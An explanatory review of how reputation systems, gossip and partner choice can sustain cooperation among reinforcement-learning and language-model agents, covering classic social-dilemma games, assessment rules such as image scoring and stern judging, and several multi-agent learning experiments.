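# Reputation systems and partner selection among reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

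## Games, reputations and learning agents

Reputation systems and partner selection can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents without an authority to enforce it. A reputation system gives agents information about how others have behaved. Partner selection, or partner choice, lets agents decide whom to deal with and when to leave. People have long relied on both in trade, and online marketplaces depend heavily on them. Computer scientists now study them among programs that learn from rewards and language models that act on instructions. The central question is whether a visible record of past behavior, or the risk of losing partners, can deter an agent from gaining at another's expense.

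Biologists and economists worked out much of the theory before such agents existed. They did so with a handful of small games.

### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to bring language models to cooperate, used these payoffs, with A's listed first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
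|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so two rational players get 1 each when they could have had 2. A game is a social dilemma if each player gains by acting selfishly, which is called defecting, but all do worse when everyone defects than when everyone cooperates.

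The donation game reduces the dilemma to a single act. A donor can accept a cost c to give a recipient a benefit b, where b is greater than c. If the donor refuses, both get nothing. When two agents act as donors to each other simultaneously, they play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets b − c if both help and nothing if neither does. If only one helps, the helper gets −c and the other gets b. The table above shows this game with b = 2 and c = 1, with one point added to every payoff. Reputation theorists like the one-sided version because it separates giving from receiving, so someone other than the recipient can return the donor's help.

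The two players in the trust game have different roles. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues used, an investor has already put $1 into a business and must decide whether to add $4. The business multiplies the investment by four, and its owner decides, without seeing the investor's choice, whether to split the proceeds equally or keep them. If the investor adds the $4, a split gives each player $10, while keeping the proceeds gives the owner $20 and the investor nothing. If the investor holds back the $4, a split leaves the investor with $6 and the owner with $2, while keeping the proceeds leaves each with $4. The owner always earns more by keeping the proceeds, so an investor who sees this holds back, and both finish with $4. A buyer who pays a distant seller in advance is in much the same position as the investor.

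Bargaining is a different problem. In the ultimatum game, the simplest example, a proposer offers a division of, for instance, 10 units, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, each side gets its outside option, which is what it would have without a deal and in this case is nothing. A responder that cares only about this one deal should accept 1 unit, and a proposer that knows this should offer no more. No move in this game is plainly the cooperative one, since every accepted offer distributes the full 10 units and the parties disagree only over shares. Bargaining can also involve coercion, which is gaining a concession by threatening to leave the other side worse off if it refuses. For example, a proposer that can credibly threaten to destroy 3 units of the responder's existing property may get the responder to accept a share of zero. A reputation for toughness, which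 is very different from one for generosity, can be useful in such a game.

### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Defection is the rational choice when players face a social dilemma only once. If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can make its help depend on the other's past conduct, which is called direct reciprocity. Its best-known strategy, tit for tat, cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. In the standard model, it can sustain cooperation if the probability of another meeting exceeds c/b.

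In much of commerce, two parties deal with each other only once. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, a review by Nowak and Sigmund (2005), traced economists' interest in the problem to the growth of one-off dealings between anonymous partners, such as online auctions. Indirect reciprocity, helping those who have helped others, can work even when no pair ever meets twice. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, direct reciprocity relies on an individual's memory, while indirect reciprocity relies on a group's collective memory. The group therefore needs a reputation signal, which is whatever others can see of an agent's past conduct, such as a score, a list of actions or a written report.

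Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, distinguished three arrangements for who learns of a donor's choice in the donation game. Under private monitoring, only the donor and the recipient see the choice. Under perfect public monitoring, everyone sees it. Gossip, a report by one agent to others about a third agent's conduct, falls between the two; in their version, the recipient broadcasts a message about the donor to the whole population. They proved that private monitoring makes indirect reciprocity impossible among self-interested agents that never meet the same partner twice. Only the recipient witnesses a refusal, and the recipient will never be able to punish it, so the donor always does better by refusing.

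### Image scores and standing

The simplest reputation signal is a count of good acts minus bad ones. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave each simulated player an "image score" that started at zero, rose by one when the player helped and fell by one when it refused. Each player's strategy was a threshold k, and it helped only recipients whose score was at least k. Players with higher payoffs left more offspring. In one run with 100 players, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1, the strategy k = 0 had displaced all others by generation 166, although each player had only about two and a half interactions per generation. Players with k = 0 help strangers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

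In the same simulations, cooperation depended on what share of the population saw each act. When about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each one, cooperative strategies made up on average 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. Nowak and Sigmund also solved a simplified version on paper and found that cooperation can be stable only if the probability of knowing the recipient's score exceeds c/b. When offspring occasionally mutated, cooperation came and went in endless cycles. Among players that nearly always help, those that help everyone do as well as those that discriminate, so the unconditional helpers can become more common by chance. Defectors then exploit them and spread, until discriminating players return.

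Image scoring also penalizes agents for refusing to help defectors. Suppose agent A, with a score of 0, meets agent D, which has refused everyone so far. A follows the threshold strategy and refuses, so its own score drops to −1. The next donor sees only that number and refuses A as it would D, even though A did what the community needs. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, described how an agent that withholds help from low scorers harms its own reputation, while one that gives to defectors erodes cooperation. According to *A tale of two defectors*, image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity at all once players sometimes err, whereas a rule based on standing can.

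An assessment rule turns an observed action into a good or bad reputation. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies these rules by the information they use. First-order rules consider only the donor's action. Second-order rules also consider the recipient's reputation, so their judgment of a refusal can depend on whom the donor refused. Third-order rules add the donor's own reputation. The table compares a two-valued form of image scoring with two second-order rules.

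| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

In the last row, both second-order rules fix the problem by letting A keep its good name after turning D away. The rules differ over an agent that helps a defector, which simple standing accepts and stern judging condemns. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that stern judging emerged from simulated natural selection. Both rules belong to the "leading eight", all of which distinguish justified from unjustified refusals. In the analysis Nowak and Sigmund reviewed in 2005, these eight were the only rules up to third order that produce cooperation and also resist invasion by every other strategy.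 *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) places simple standing at the lenient end of the eight and stern judging at the strict end.

The repair requires a lot of information. To judge A's refusal, an observer must know D's standing at the time, which depends on how D treated its own earlier partners and on what their standing was. Most of the theory assumes public assessment, in which everyone holds the same opinion of each agent. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* calls this "a strong idealization". Under private assessment, an observer that thinks well of D will count A's refusal as an offence, while another that thinks badly of D will approve. They then disagree about A too, and will disagree again about whoever refuses A next. Nowak and Sigmund noted in 2005 that errors of perception can undermine cooperation in this way, and that gossip might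 reduce the disagreement or might spread false rumours.

### When a good name is worth its cost

Helping lowers an agent's payoff now and raises it later, so it is worthwhile only if the agent gives later payoffs enough weight. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff one round later is worth now. It can also represent the probability that another round takes place.

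Zhu and colleagues derived the threshold for a donation game without a fixed end. Agents alternate between the roles of donor and recipient, always with new partners, and everyone sees every act. All of them help until somebody refuses, and one refusal ends all future help. A donor that refuses saves c now. It forfeits the benefit it would have received next round, less the cost of helping in the round after, and so on:

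γb − γ²c + γ³b − γ⁴c + …

Taken in pairs, the terms form a geometric series with the sum γ(b − γc)/(1 − γ²). Helping is worthwhile if this sum is at least c. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ² gives γb − γ²c ≥ c − γ²c. The γ²c cancels, and what remains is γb ≥ c, or

γ ≥ c/b.

A donor should help only if the next round's benefit, discounted once, covers today's cost. With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is γ = 0.2. At that value, a refuser forfeits future payoffs of 1 − 0.04 + 0.04 − 0.0016 + 0.0016 − …, which sum to 1, the amount saved by refusing. At γ = 0.9, a lifetime of alternately helping and being helped is worth about 18.4 to the donor, while refusing is worth nothing. At γ = 0.1, that lifetime is worth about −0.5, so the donor should refuse.

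The condition is easy to meet, but it relies on a crude punishment, in which one refusal makes everybody stop helping everybody. A single mistake then ends cooperation across the whole population, which is why Nowak and Sigmund argued in 2005 that retaliation should fall only on the cheater. Zhu and colleagues used a targeted punishment in their proof for gossip, with donors refusing only those whom a recipient has reported for defecting. This brings back the problem with image scoring. If the report contains only the donor's action, a donor that refuses a marked recipient gets a mark too, so whenever γ is above c/b it would do better to help than to carry out the punishment. Tewolde and colleagues avoided this with a standing rule, under which only a defection against a partner in good standing counts, and they noted that agents need the longer, higher-order record to apply it. For shorter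 records they proved only that no agent gains by deviating if it expects to be punished, whether or not the others would have reason to punish it.

Reputation cannot sustain cooperation among rational agents who know which round is last, even if records are perfect. Suppose everybody knows that the game has ten rounds. In the tenth, a donor gains nothing from a good reputation, so it refuses to give. Conduct in the ninth round then cannot affect the tenth, so donors refuse in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Zhu and colleagues proved that universal defection is the only outcome in which every agent acts rationally at every stage of such a game. Experimenters who want to test reputation fairly therefore have to avoid a known last round. Tewolde and colleagues set the chance of a further round at 0.8, though in practice they ran 15 rounds each time and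 weighted the later payoffs by the probability of getting that far.

Universal defection is also an equilibrium when the game has no known end. If all the other agents refuse to help regardless of the record, an agent that helps loses c and gets nothing back, however patient it is. Wei and colleagues found the same in group games, where unconditional defection is stable under every assessment rule. So the condition γ ≥ c/b establishes that cooperation can last once agents expect it of one another, but doesn't guarantee that they will come to expect it.

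### Agents that learn and agents that have read

Whether a population reaches that outcome depends heavily on where its members' strategies come from, which differs sharply between reinforcement-learning and language-model agents.

A reinforcement-learning agent starts without a strategy. It tries actions, more or less at random at first, and gradually favours those that bring more reward. It has no built-in rule for refusing agents with low scores. Early in training, the scores mean little because the agents that earned them were acting at random, and a good score brings no benefit because other agents don't yet respond to it. The agents have to learn to seek a good reputation and to reward it in others at more or less the same time. Tewolde and colleagues noted from earlier research that agents that learn independently tend to settle on defection in one-shot dilemmas. When a population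 of such learners does come to cooperate, the explanation must lie in the rewards, in what the agents could observe and in how the designer set up their training. The drawback of these agents is that researchers have to build them for one particular game.

A language-model agent is a pretrained model that receives a description of the situation and a goal, and then chooses actions, usually without further training. It can play any game that can be described in words. Its training text includes a great deal about seller ratings, gossip and very probably the prisoner's dilemma itself, so it may cooperate in the first round because it recognises the problem. Tewolde and colleagues withheld the names of their games and gave the actions neutral labels to reduce this effect. Their models still did best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it is simple and perhaps, they suspected, because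 it is so common in training text. However, all the recent models they tested defected almost every time in one-shot games without a reputation system, so familiarity with a game does not necessarily lead a model to cooperate.

Ideas about reputation can also enter through the prompt. Zhu and colleagues told their agents to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and pointed out that this objective does not prescribe cooperation or the tracking of reputations. But the instructions for recipients also suggested using the public log to follow a donor's past behaviour and judge its trustworthiness, which comes close to describing a reputation system. Such an experiment tests whether a model can apply a familiar idea when it is relevant, and is weak evidence that self-interest alone would have produced the idea. It may still be the more useful test for predicting how commercial agents will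 treat one another, because those agents will mostly be language models trained on the same kind of text and given prompts of their own.

Researchers have drawn five conclusions about what reputation and partner choice can do among reinforcement-learning and language-model agents. Some hold that partner choice is enough to make selfish reinforcement learners cooperate, because agents that exploit others run out of partners. Others argue that reinforcement learners can develop their own reputation norms by learning to judge others and act on those judgments. Some researchers working on language models claim that gossip in ordinary language lets agents identify and exclude defectors without a central record-keeper. Sceptics reply that a bad reputation deters an agent only if it has money to lose and cannot easily take a new identity. A fifth view is that reputation can reward aggression in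 bargaining, because others are more willing to give in to an agent known for carrying out its threats.

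## The case for partner choice among reinforcement learners

If partner choice is enough to make selfish learners cooperate, the owner of an online market could get its customers' programs to cooperate without changing their rewards. Earlier researchers often did change learning agents' rewards, for example by giving them a preference for equal outcomes. A market owner can't do this to programs that belong to its customers, but it can decide how those programs find one another and what they see before they deal.

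### The founding experiment

Most of this case rests on an experiment in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019). The agents learned by Q-learning, in which an agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and corrects its estimates as payoffs come in. Their only rewards were the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 3 each, two defectors got 1 each, and when a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0.

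In each round, every agent saw the last action of every other agent and chose one of them to play with. The chosen agent could not refuse. Several agents could choose the same partner, so a popular agent might play many games in a round, while one that nobody chose played only the game it had started. Each pair played once, and both agents could see the other's last action. Every agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for playing. Agents received no reward for the choice itself, so they could learn to choose well only from the payoffs of the games that followed. To keep exploring, they chose partners at random 10% of the time and moves at random 5% of the time.

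An agent that saw only its partner's last action had four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy that action or do the opposite. Anastassacos and colleagues called copying tit for tat, but the partner had often taken that action towards a different agent, so the strategy is closer to image scoring than to tit for tat between two players who meet repeatedly.

The simulation ran 14 times. In a control with random pairing, agents soon learned to defect and never learned anything else. Agents that chose their own partners ended up cooperating after going through three other phases.

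### From exploitation to cooperation

In the first phase, nearly all the agents learned to defect. They had not yet learned to choose partners, so cooperating did not help an agent attract good ones. Cooperating also lowered an agent's score by 1 point in every game, whatever its partner did.

The second phase began after about 2,500 episodes, when the agents had become better at choosing partners. They now picked partners that had just cooperated, and then defected against them. Picking a cooperator raised a defector's payoff from 1 to 4, so agents first used one another's records to find partners to exploit. Mutual defection fell steeply and exploitation rose. Cooperators received most of the selections at this point but earned about as much as everybody else, because they got 0 from each game in which their partner exploited them.

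Being chosen often became valuable once some of the agents choosing partners also cooperated, which they did at first through random exploration. An agent that exploits a cooperator in the one game it starts gets 4, while an agent that cooperates in that game and in two more with cooperators that chose it gets 9. Popular agents also had a reason to defect against a partner that had just defected and would probably do so again, because defecting against a defector earns 1 and cooperating earns 0.

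In the third phase, from about episode 5,000, more and more agents learned to retaliate in this way, and exploitation dropped sharply. Exploiters could not tell unconditional cooperators from tit-for-tat agents that had recently cooperated, so as tit-for-tat agents became more common, exploiters increasingly got a payoff of 1 instead of 4. Mutual cooperation overtook exploitation as the most common outcome at around episode 10,000. By then, 90% of the agents that others chose had cooperated in their last game. After about 15,000 episodes, the population entered its fourth phase, in which most games ended in mutual cooperation and most agents played tit for tat.

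Partner choice did not produce this result alone. Agents could not refuse a game, so a defector could always start one, and defection became unprofitable only when its partners retaliated. But retaliation spread only because partner choice had already made cooperators worth imitating. Without partner choice, the population would have stayed in the first phase, as the randomly paired agents did.

As with image scoring, a tit-for-tat agent that punished a defector damaged its own record, so others were less likely to choose it in the next round. Unconditional cooperators avoided this damage and earned the most, but they relied on tit-for-tat agents to limit defection. A similar imbalance drove the cycles in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. Anastassacos and colleagues reported no such cycles, though they accepted that too few tit-for-tat agents would endanger cooperation. A standing rule would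 protect the punishers, but the agents in their study neither had one nor could learn one.

Cooperation also depended on how much the agents explored. With more exploration they went through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end, because random defections are harmful in a population of cooperators. With too little, they failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. The payoffs also helped cooperation, because the worst result of a game was 0, the same as not playing, so an agent never lost anything when others chose it. In games like the donation game, where a defector can leave its partner worse off than before, an agent would be harmed if defectors often chose it.

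### Leaving instead of choosing

In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) objected that agents can rarely inspect a whole population and force a partnership on whichever member they like. They gave their agents only the option to leave a partner. Twenty agents started in random pairs and played 20 rounds per episode. Payoffs were the same as before, except that exploiting a cooperator earned 5. Before each round, either member of a pair could end the partnership, and both then joined a pool of agents to be paired again at random. Each agent saw only its current partner's last action.

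Cooperation still emerged, but by a different route. The agents learned when to leave a partner well before they learned to cooperate. Many settled on a rule called Out-for-Tat, staying with partners that cooperated and leaving those that defected. Leung and Turrini explained that this rule is easier to learn than tit for tat because a cooperative partner is worth keeping however an agent plans to play, and an agent loses nothing by leaving a defector. Once the rule spread, the few cooperators could find one another and stay together. Mutual cooperation overtook mutual defection after about 20,000 episodes. Nearly 80% of agents cooperated by episode 100,000, and in longer runs the share levelled off at around 85%. Under random matching, defection became dominant, as usual.

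Two agents that cooperate throughout an episode earn 60 each. A defector that exploits one cooperator, loses it and then meets only other defectors earns 5 + 19 = 24. If the pool were full of unconditional cooperators, the defector could earn 5 every time, or 100 in total. Leaving therefore punishes a defector only if it does no better with its next partners. In this experiment it usually didn't, partly because cooperators had paired off and partly because each agent's last action was visible to its new partner, which could then defect at once.

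The main theoretical worry about letting players leave their partners is that cheats can escape retaliation. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, studied both this effect and the benefit of leaving in an evolutionary model. They found that the benefit was larger, with average cooperation substantially higher when players could leave.

Agents also need better partners to switch to. Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini (2024), in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, placed 1,000 agents in a network with an average of 30 neighbours each. The agents learned by reinforcement when to cut a tie, but took up cooperation or defection by imitating more successful neighbours. Full cooperation emerged only if agents could change their ties quickly relative to the pace of imitation. Otherwise defection spread first,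 and some agents learned to stay with every partner because a random replacement would probably be a defector too. The same problem is likely to be worse for a party facing a coercive bargainer, because that party may have no other partner.

### Why sorting helps

These results came from simulations, which left open why a rule about leaving should change what selfish agents learn. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) gives an answer for learners that adjust their probability of cooperating in the direction that has brought more reward. In its game, an agent gains b if its partner cooperates, and gains c by defecting, whatever the partner does. The payoffs in the founding experiment fit this pattern, with b = 3 and c = 1. The agents in the 2026 model could not see any records, so they could not retaliate, and they followed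 a leaving rule imposed by the researchers. The model therefore isolates the effect of sorting agents into pairs.

Consider an episode of two rounds under Out-for-Tat. Let y be the probability that a given partner cooperates, and m the average of y across the population. An agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, which cooperates with probability m. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if that partner cooperated too, and otherwise draws a new one. Its chance of meeting cooperation in the second round is therefore the average of y², for the partners it keeps, plus (1 − m)m, for the new ones. Subtracting m from this leaves

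average of y² − m²,

which is the variance of y. Cooperating in the first round thus improves the second round by b times the variance. Cooperation costs c in each of the two rounds, so the agents learn to cooperate more if

b × variance > 2c.

If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is zero and a cooperator gains nothing by keeping its partner, since all the others are just as good. If half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the variance is 0.16. With the values Russell and colleagues used in their simulations, b = 3 and c = 0.1, the left side is 0.48 and the right side is 0.2, so cooperation grows. They proved that agents always learn to defect if pairs never separate or separate after every round.

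The condition is hard to meet in short episodes. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 1/4, so b must be more than eight times c, although Russell and colleagues state only the looser requirement that b be more than four times c. The founding experiment's payoffs would meet neither requirement. Longer episodes relax the condition because a good partner is worth more the longer an agent can keep it.

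Cooperation needs variety among the agents, and in the simulations a higher learning rate produced that variety even among identical learners. Agents that reacted strongly to their own chance experiences drifted apart, which let a group of cooperators form. A lack of variety may also partly explain why the original agents failed when they explored too little.

Russell and colleagues' populations, however, split into one cluster that nearly always cooperated and another that nearly always defected. Russell and colleagues also found that the reverse of Out-for-Tat, under which only pairs of defectors stay together, does as well as Out-for-Tat in two-round episodes, because it keeps defectors paired with one another. Sorting can protect cooperators from defectors, but it doesn't make all the defectors cooperate. Far more agents ended up cooperating in the earlier experiments, where they could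 also retaliate.

### When choice was not enough

The result hardest to reconcile with this view is in Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*. They gave each agent a public score that rose by 1 when it cooperated and fell by 1 when it defected. In some versions, agents used these scores to choose a partner for the next ten rounds. After every round, agents could also punish either their own partner (direct punishment) or a member of another pair (third-party punishment). Punishing a defector added 2 to the punisher's score, and punishing a cooperator subtracted 3.

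Punishment reduced the target's reward by 3 and the punisher's by 10, but an agent that punished a defector also received a bonus. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested bonuses of 7 and 12. With a bonus of 7, the agents never learned to punish, and every population failed to cooperate, including those that could choose partners by score. Punishing a defector still lost the punisher 3 overall, and the researchers had expected the better partners that come with a good score to make up for this loss. With a bonus of 12, the punisher gained 2 overall, and every population learned to cooperate.

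This counts against the claim that partner choice works without any change to rewards, since cooperation here needed an added reward for punishing defectors. But too much else differed for this to be a failed replication. The populations had five agents, each choice lasted ten rounds, and the record was a running total instead of a single action. Dasgupta and Musolesi did not test partner choice in a population without punishment. They did test public scores with neither, and all the agents ended up defecting.

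Once punishment was profitable, partner choice modestly helped some populations and slightly hindered others. Populations with direct punishment cooperated more when agents could choose partners, and they achieved the highest total reward. Those with third-party punishment took slightly longer to reach cooperation when agents also had to learn to choose partners. Agents in all of these populations learned to choose cooperators nearly every time, so they had evidently learned to use the scores, but choosing good partners wasn't enough to make cooperation profitable.

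### Records, identities and memory

In the founding experiment, every agent could see every other agent's last action. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) repeated the set-up with 30 agents that remembered only what others had last done to them. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20% of games when only the choosing agent learned from the pairing. It rose above 40% when both agents learned, but exploitation remained the most common outcome. The agents tended to keep choosing partners they knew, with an average of only 1.5 different partners per episode, and were unprepared when those partners changed strategy.

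Leung and colleagues let one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember what both players did. Mutual cooperation then rose to more than 90% of games, and agents chose 4.26 different partners on average. In a population of 50, the rate fell to about 85%, but adding a second observer brought it back above 90%. Partner choice therefore needs some information about how agents treat third parties, but not a complete public register. However, the observers in this model always saw correctly and could not lie. Dasgupta and Musolesi also assumed complete and honest scores. None of these experiments tested partner choice with false records, which an exploiter would have an incentive to spread.

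*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) describes experiments in which agents saw one, five or ten of their neighbours' past actions. The longer histories delayed the final outcome because they let agents pick out cooperators while avoiding those that retaliate. The founding experiment used a short record, which made agents easy to study but kept exploiters from telling cooperators and retaliators apart. This was one of the main reasons exploitation declined in that experiment.

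The same work tested agents that could see their neighbours' identities. With visible identities and one past action, mutual cooperation was not widespread even though agents could choose their partners. With five or ten past actions, agents relied less on identity and spread their choices more widely. These results seem to conflict with the common assumption that lasting, recognizable identities help cooperation. One possible explanation is that a learner that treats each neighbour separately has to learn how to deal with each one from scratch, while a learner that sees only actions can apply what it learns to all of them.

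A one-action record could also let an antisocial agent cooperate now and then to attract a partner and then exploit it. Dasgupta and Musolesi pointed out this risk and noted that Anastassacos and colleagues had not explored it. The agents in that study could hardly have learned the strategy, because an agent has to know whether its own record is currently good to time a betrayal, and the playing network saw only the partner's last action. The stable cooperation of the fourth phase is therefore weak evidence about how agents that can keep track of their own reputation would behave.

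No agent in these studies could abandon its identity and return under a new one. Agents in the founding experiment would have had little reason to do so, because a single act of cooperation replaced a bad record with a good one. Longer records would make a bad reputation harder to repair, so exploiters would gain more from a new identity.

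## The case that reinforcement learners can acquire reputation norms

Agents that cannot choose their partners can still refuse to help those with a bad record. If enough of them do so, agents that exploit others lose help they would otherwise have received. This requires a reputation norm, which is a shared way of judging conduct and a shared practice of acting on those judgments. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learners can acquire both parts, learning to judge others and to take account of how others judge them. If so, designers would not have to work out the right assessment rule for every new setting. But most of the experiments behind this view supply part of the norm in advance, so the strength of their evidence depends on how much the agents still had to learn.

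### Why a norm is hard to start

Consider a donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, in which agents take turns as donor and recipient. A donor that helps carries a good label until it next gives, and a donor that refuses carries a bad one. Let x be the share of donors that help good recipients and refuse bad ones, and suppose that all other donors always refuse. Helping costs c now and adds γbx to the expected payoff of the next round, so it is worthwhile only if

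γbx > c.

When every donor discriminates, x is 1 and the threshold is the c/b that Zhu and colleagues derived. With the numbers here, x has to exceed 1/4.5, or about 22%. An agent that gives up 1 to help gets back 0.45 on average if 10% of donors discriminate, and 1.35 if 30% do.

Untrained agents don't respond to labels, so x is effectively zero at the start, and the agents learn to refuse everyone before a good label can become worth earning.

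Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, divided the difficulty into two coordination problems. Agents have to agree on how to assign labels and on what the labels mean. The labels in this study were 0 and 1. Under stern judging, a population can sustain cooperation by helping either only agents labelled 1 or only agents labelled 0. If both conventions exist side by side, the followers of each refuse to help the followers of the other.

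To test the second problem alone, the researchers imposed stern judging on ten Q-learners, which only had to learn how to respond to the labels. The agents met random partners in a prisoner's dilemma built from two simultaneous donations, with 200 encounters in each of 10,000 episodes. When b was five times c, they did little better than under a useless rule that labelled everybody bad. Even when b was ten times c, cooperation reached only about 40%. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy whoever is doing well, had predicted about 70% at the lower ratio. An imitator can copy a complete, successful strategy, while a Q-learner has to build one from its own payoffs, which favour defection early in training.

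### Seeds and internal rewards

Anastassacos and colleagues first tried seeding the population with agents that never learned and helped only those with a good label. With b still at five times c, cooperation jumped once two of the ten agents were seeds, and the learners adopted the seeds' strategy. The calculation above gives the same threshold. With two seeds, two of a learner's nine possible partners are seeds, so at the study's discount factor of 0.99 a good label is worth 0.99 × 5 × 2/9 = 1.1, just over the cost of 1. With one seed it is worth 0.55, which is below the cost.

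The learners acquired a conditional strategy, since an agent that helped everyone would have lost its good label under stern judging. But the designers had supplied the assessment rule, a central judge to apply it, and enough norm-followers to make following the norm rewarding from the first episode. The experiment shows that selfish learners will adopt an existing norm under those conditions, which is much easier than starting one.

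The second remedy was an internal reward that the researchers called introspection. Each agent's reward became a weighted average of its real payoff and the payoff its strategy would earn against a copy of itself. Two cooperating copies earn b − c each, and two defecting copies earn nothing. If the internal part has weight w, cooperating adds w(b − c) to the reward and subtracts (1 − w)c. The gain exceeds the loss when w is greater than c/b, which was 0.2 in this experiment. The researchers' preferred setting used a w of at least 0.4. At that weight, cooperating earns a higher reward than defecting even if nobody keeps records, so the internal reward accounts for most of the improvement.

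With introspection alone, cooperation reached at most 75% because agents did not agree on what the labels meant. Some helped agents labelled 1, and others helped agents labelled 0. Adding seed agents as 5% of the population resolved the split and raised cooperation to at least 90%.

More recent work suggests that learners are not always stuck in defection. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that a set of strategies is stable among Q-learners if every action it prescribes earns strictly more over the long run than the alternatives. When agents can always see reputations, the strategies associated with all of the leading eight rules meet this condition if γ > c/b. For image scoring, if agents see a recipient's reputation with probability q and otherwise assume it is good, the condition becomes γq > c/b. In the image scoring case, however,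 the researchers fixed in advance that agents would refuse bad recipients. They also found that Q-learners starting from unconditional defection could reach each of the eight cooperative strategies.

Geng and colleagues attributed escapes from defection to chance. A learner updates its estimates from a limited batch of encounters, and a lucky batch can make cooperation look profitable for long enough to spread. These fluctuations shrink with the square root of the batch size, so learners that update from fewer encounters escape sooner. The failure in the 2021 study may therefore partly result from how its agents were trained. But in both studies, the designers supplied the assessment rule.

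Learners can also cooperate for reasons unrelated to reputation. Geng and colleagues found that in a one-shot donation game with no records, agents that begin with optimistic estimates can end up cooperating most of the time, but only if their exploration rate stays below 1 − √(c/b), where c is what the donor gives up and b is what the recipient gains. When b is five times c, that limit is about 55%. Defection would still earn these agents more, but they usually don't try it often enough to learn this. A high rate of cooperation is therefore weak evidence of a norm unless the same agents defect when the researchers remove the reputations.

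### Norms that treat groups differently

A designer who supplies the assessment rule also decides whom it favours. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) divided a population into a majority and a minority and let the rule depend on whether donor and recipient belonged to the same group. One of the 256 possible rules applies stern judging within groups and simple standing between them, so an agent that helps a defector loses its good reputation only if the defector is from its own group. Agents could also treat the two groups differently when deciding whom to help.

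Smit and Santos analysed which strategies are stable and found that a defecting majority made cooperation unsustainable in the minority, even among the minority's own members. A defecting minority did not have this effect on the majority. They then trained Q-learners under selected rules. The learners cooperated less on average than the stability analysis suggested, and fewer rules led to cooperation that was fair to both groups. When the benefit of cooperation was low, the learners needed some cooperators in the population at the start.

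The designers also built a hint into the learning procedure. When an agent received a donation, it credited the benefit to its last action as a donor. This directly linked giving to later receiving, a link that an ordinary Q-learner would have to discover among many other influences on its payoffs. The agents learned whom to help, but the designers had chosen the rule for judging them.

### A built-in motive

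Another way around the starting problem is to give agents a built-in motivation to seek a good reputation before anyone rewards it. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) built such agents and compared them with people in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) presented the same experiment and statistics with an updated interpretation in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

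The experiment used a video game called Clean Up. Five players earn points by picking apples in an orchard, while pollution builds up in a river some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and stop growing once pollution passes a certain level. Players can't pick apples while cleaning the river, so each would prefer the others to clean it.

The agents' reward was

points − α × (shortfall below the group's average cleaning) − β × (excess above it).

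For each agent, the researchers drew α from between 2.4 and 3.0 and β from between 0.16 and 0.20. Falling behind the group was therefore penalised about 15 times as heavily as getting ahead of it by the same amount. In the identifiable condition, every agent could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned, and human players saw differently coloured figures with a bar for each person's contribution. In the anonymous condition, heavy noise obscured this information for the agents, and human players saw identical figures and only their own bar.

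| | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Agents: group's points | 604 | 339 |
| Agents: steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 |
| People: group's points | 1,227 | 982 |
| People: steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 |

Each condition had 120 agents, and 120 people played in both conditions. The agents' and people's versions of the game had different lengths and settings, so only the differences between conditions are comparable. The agents' score rose by 78% and the people's by 25% when players could identify one another.

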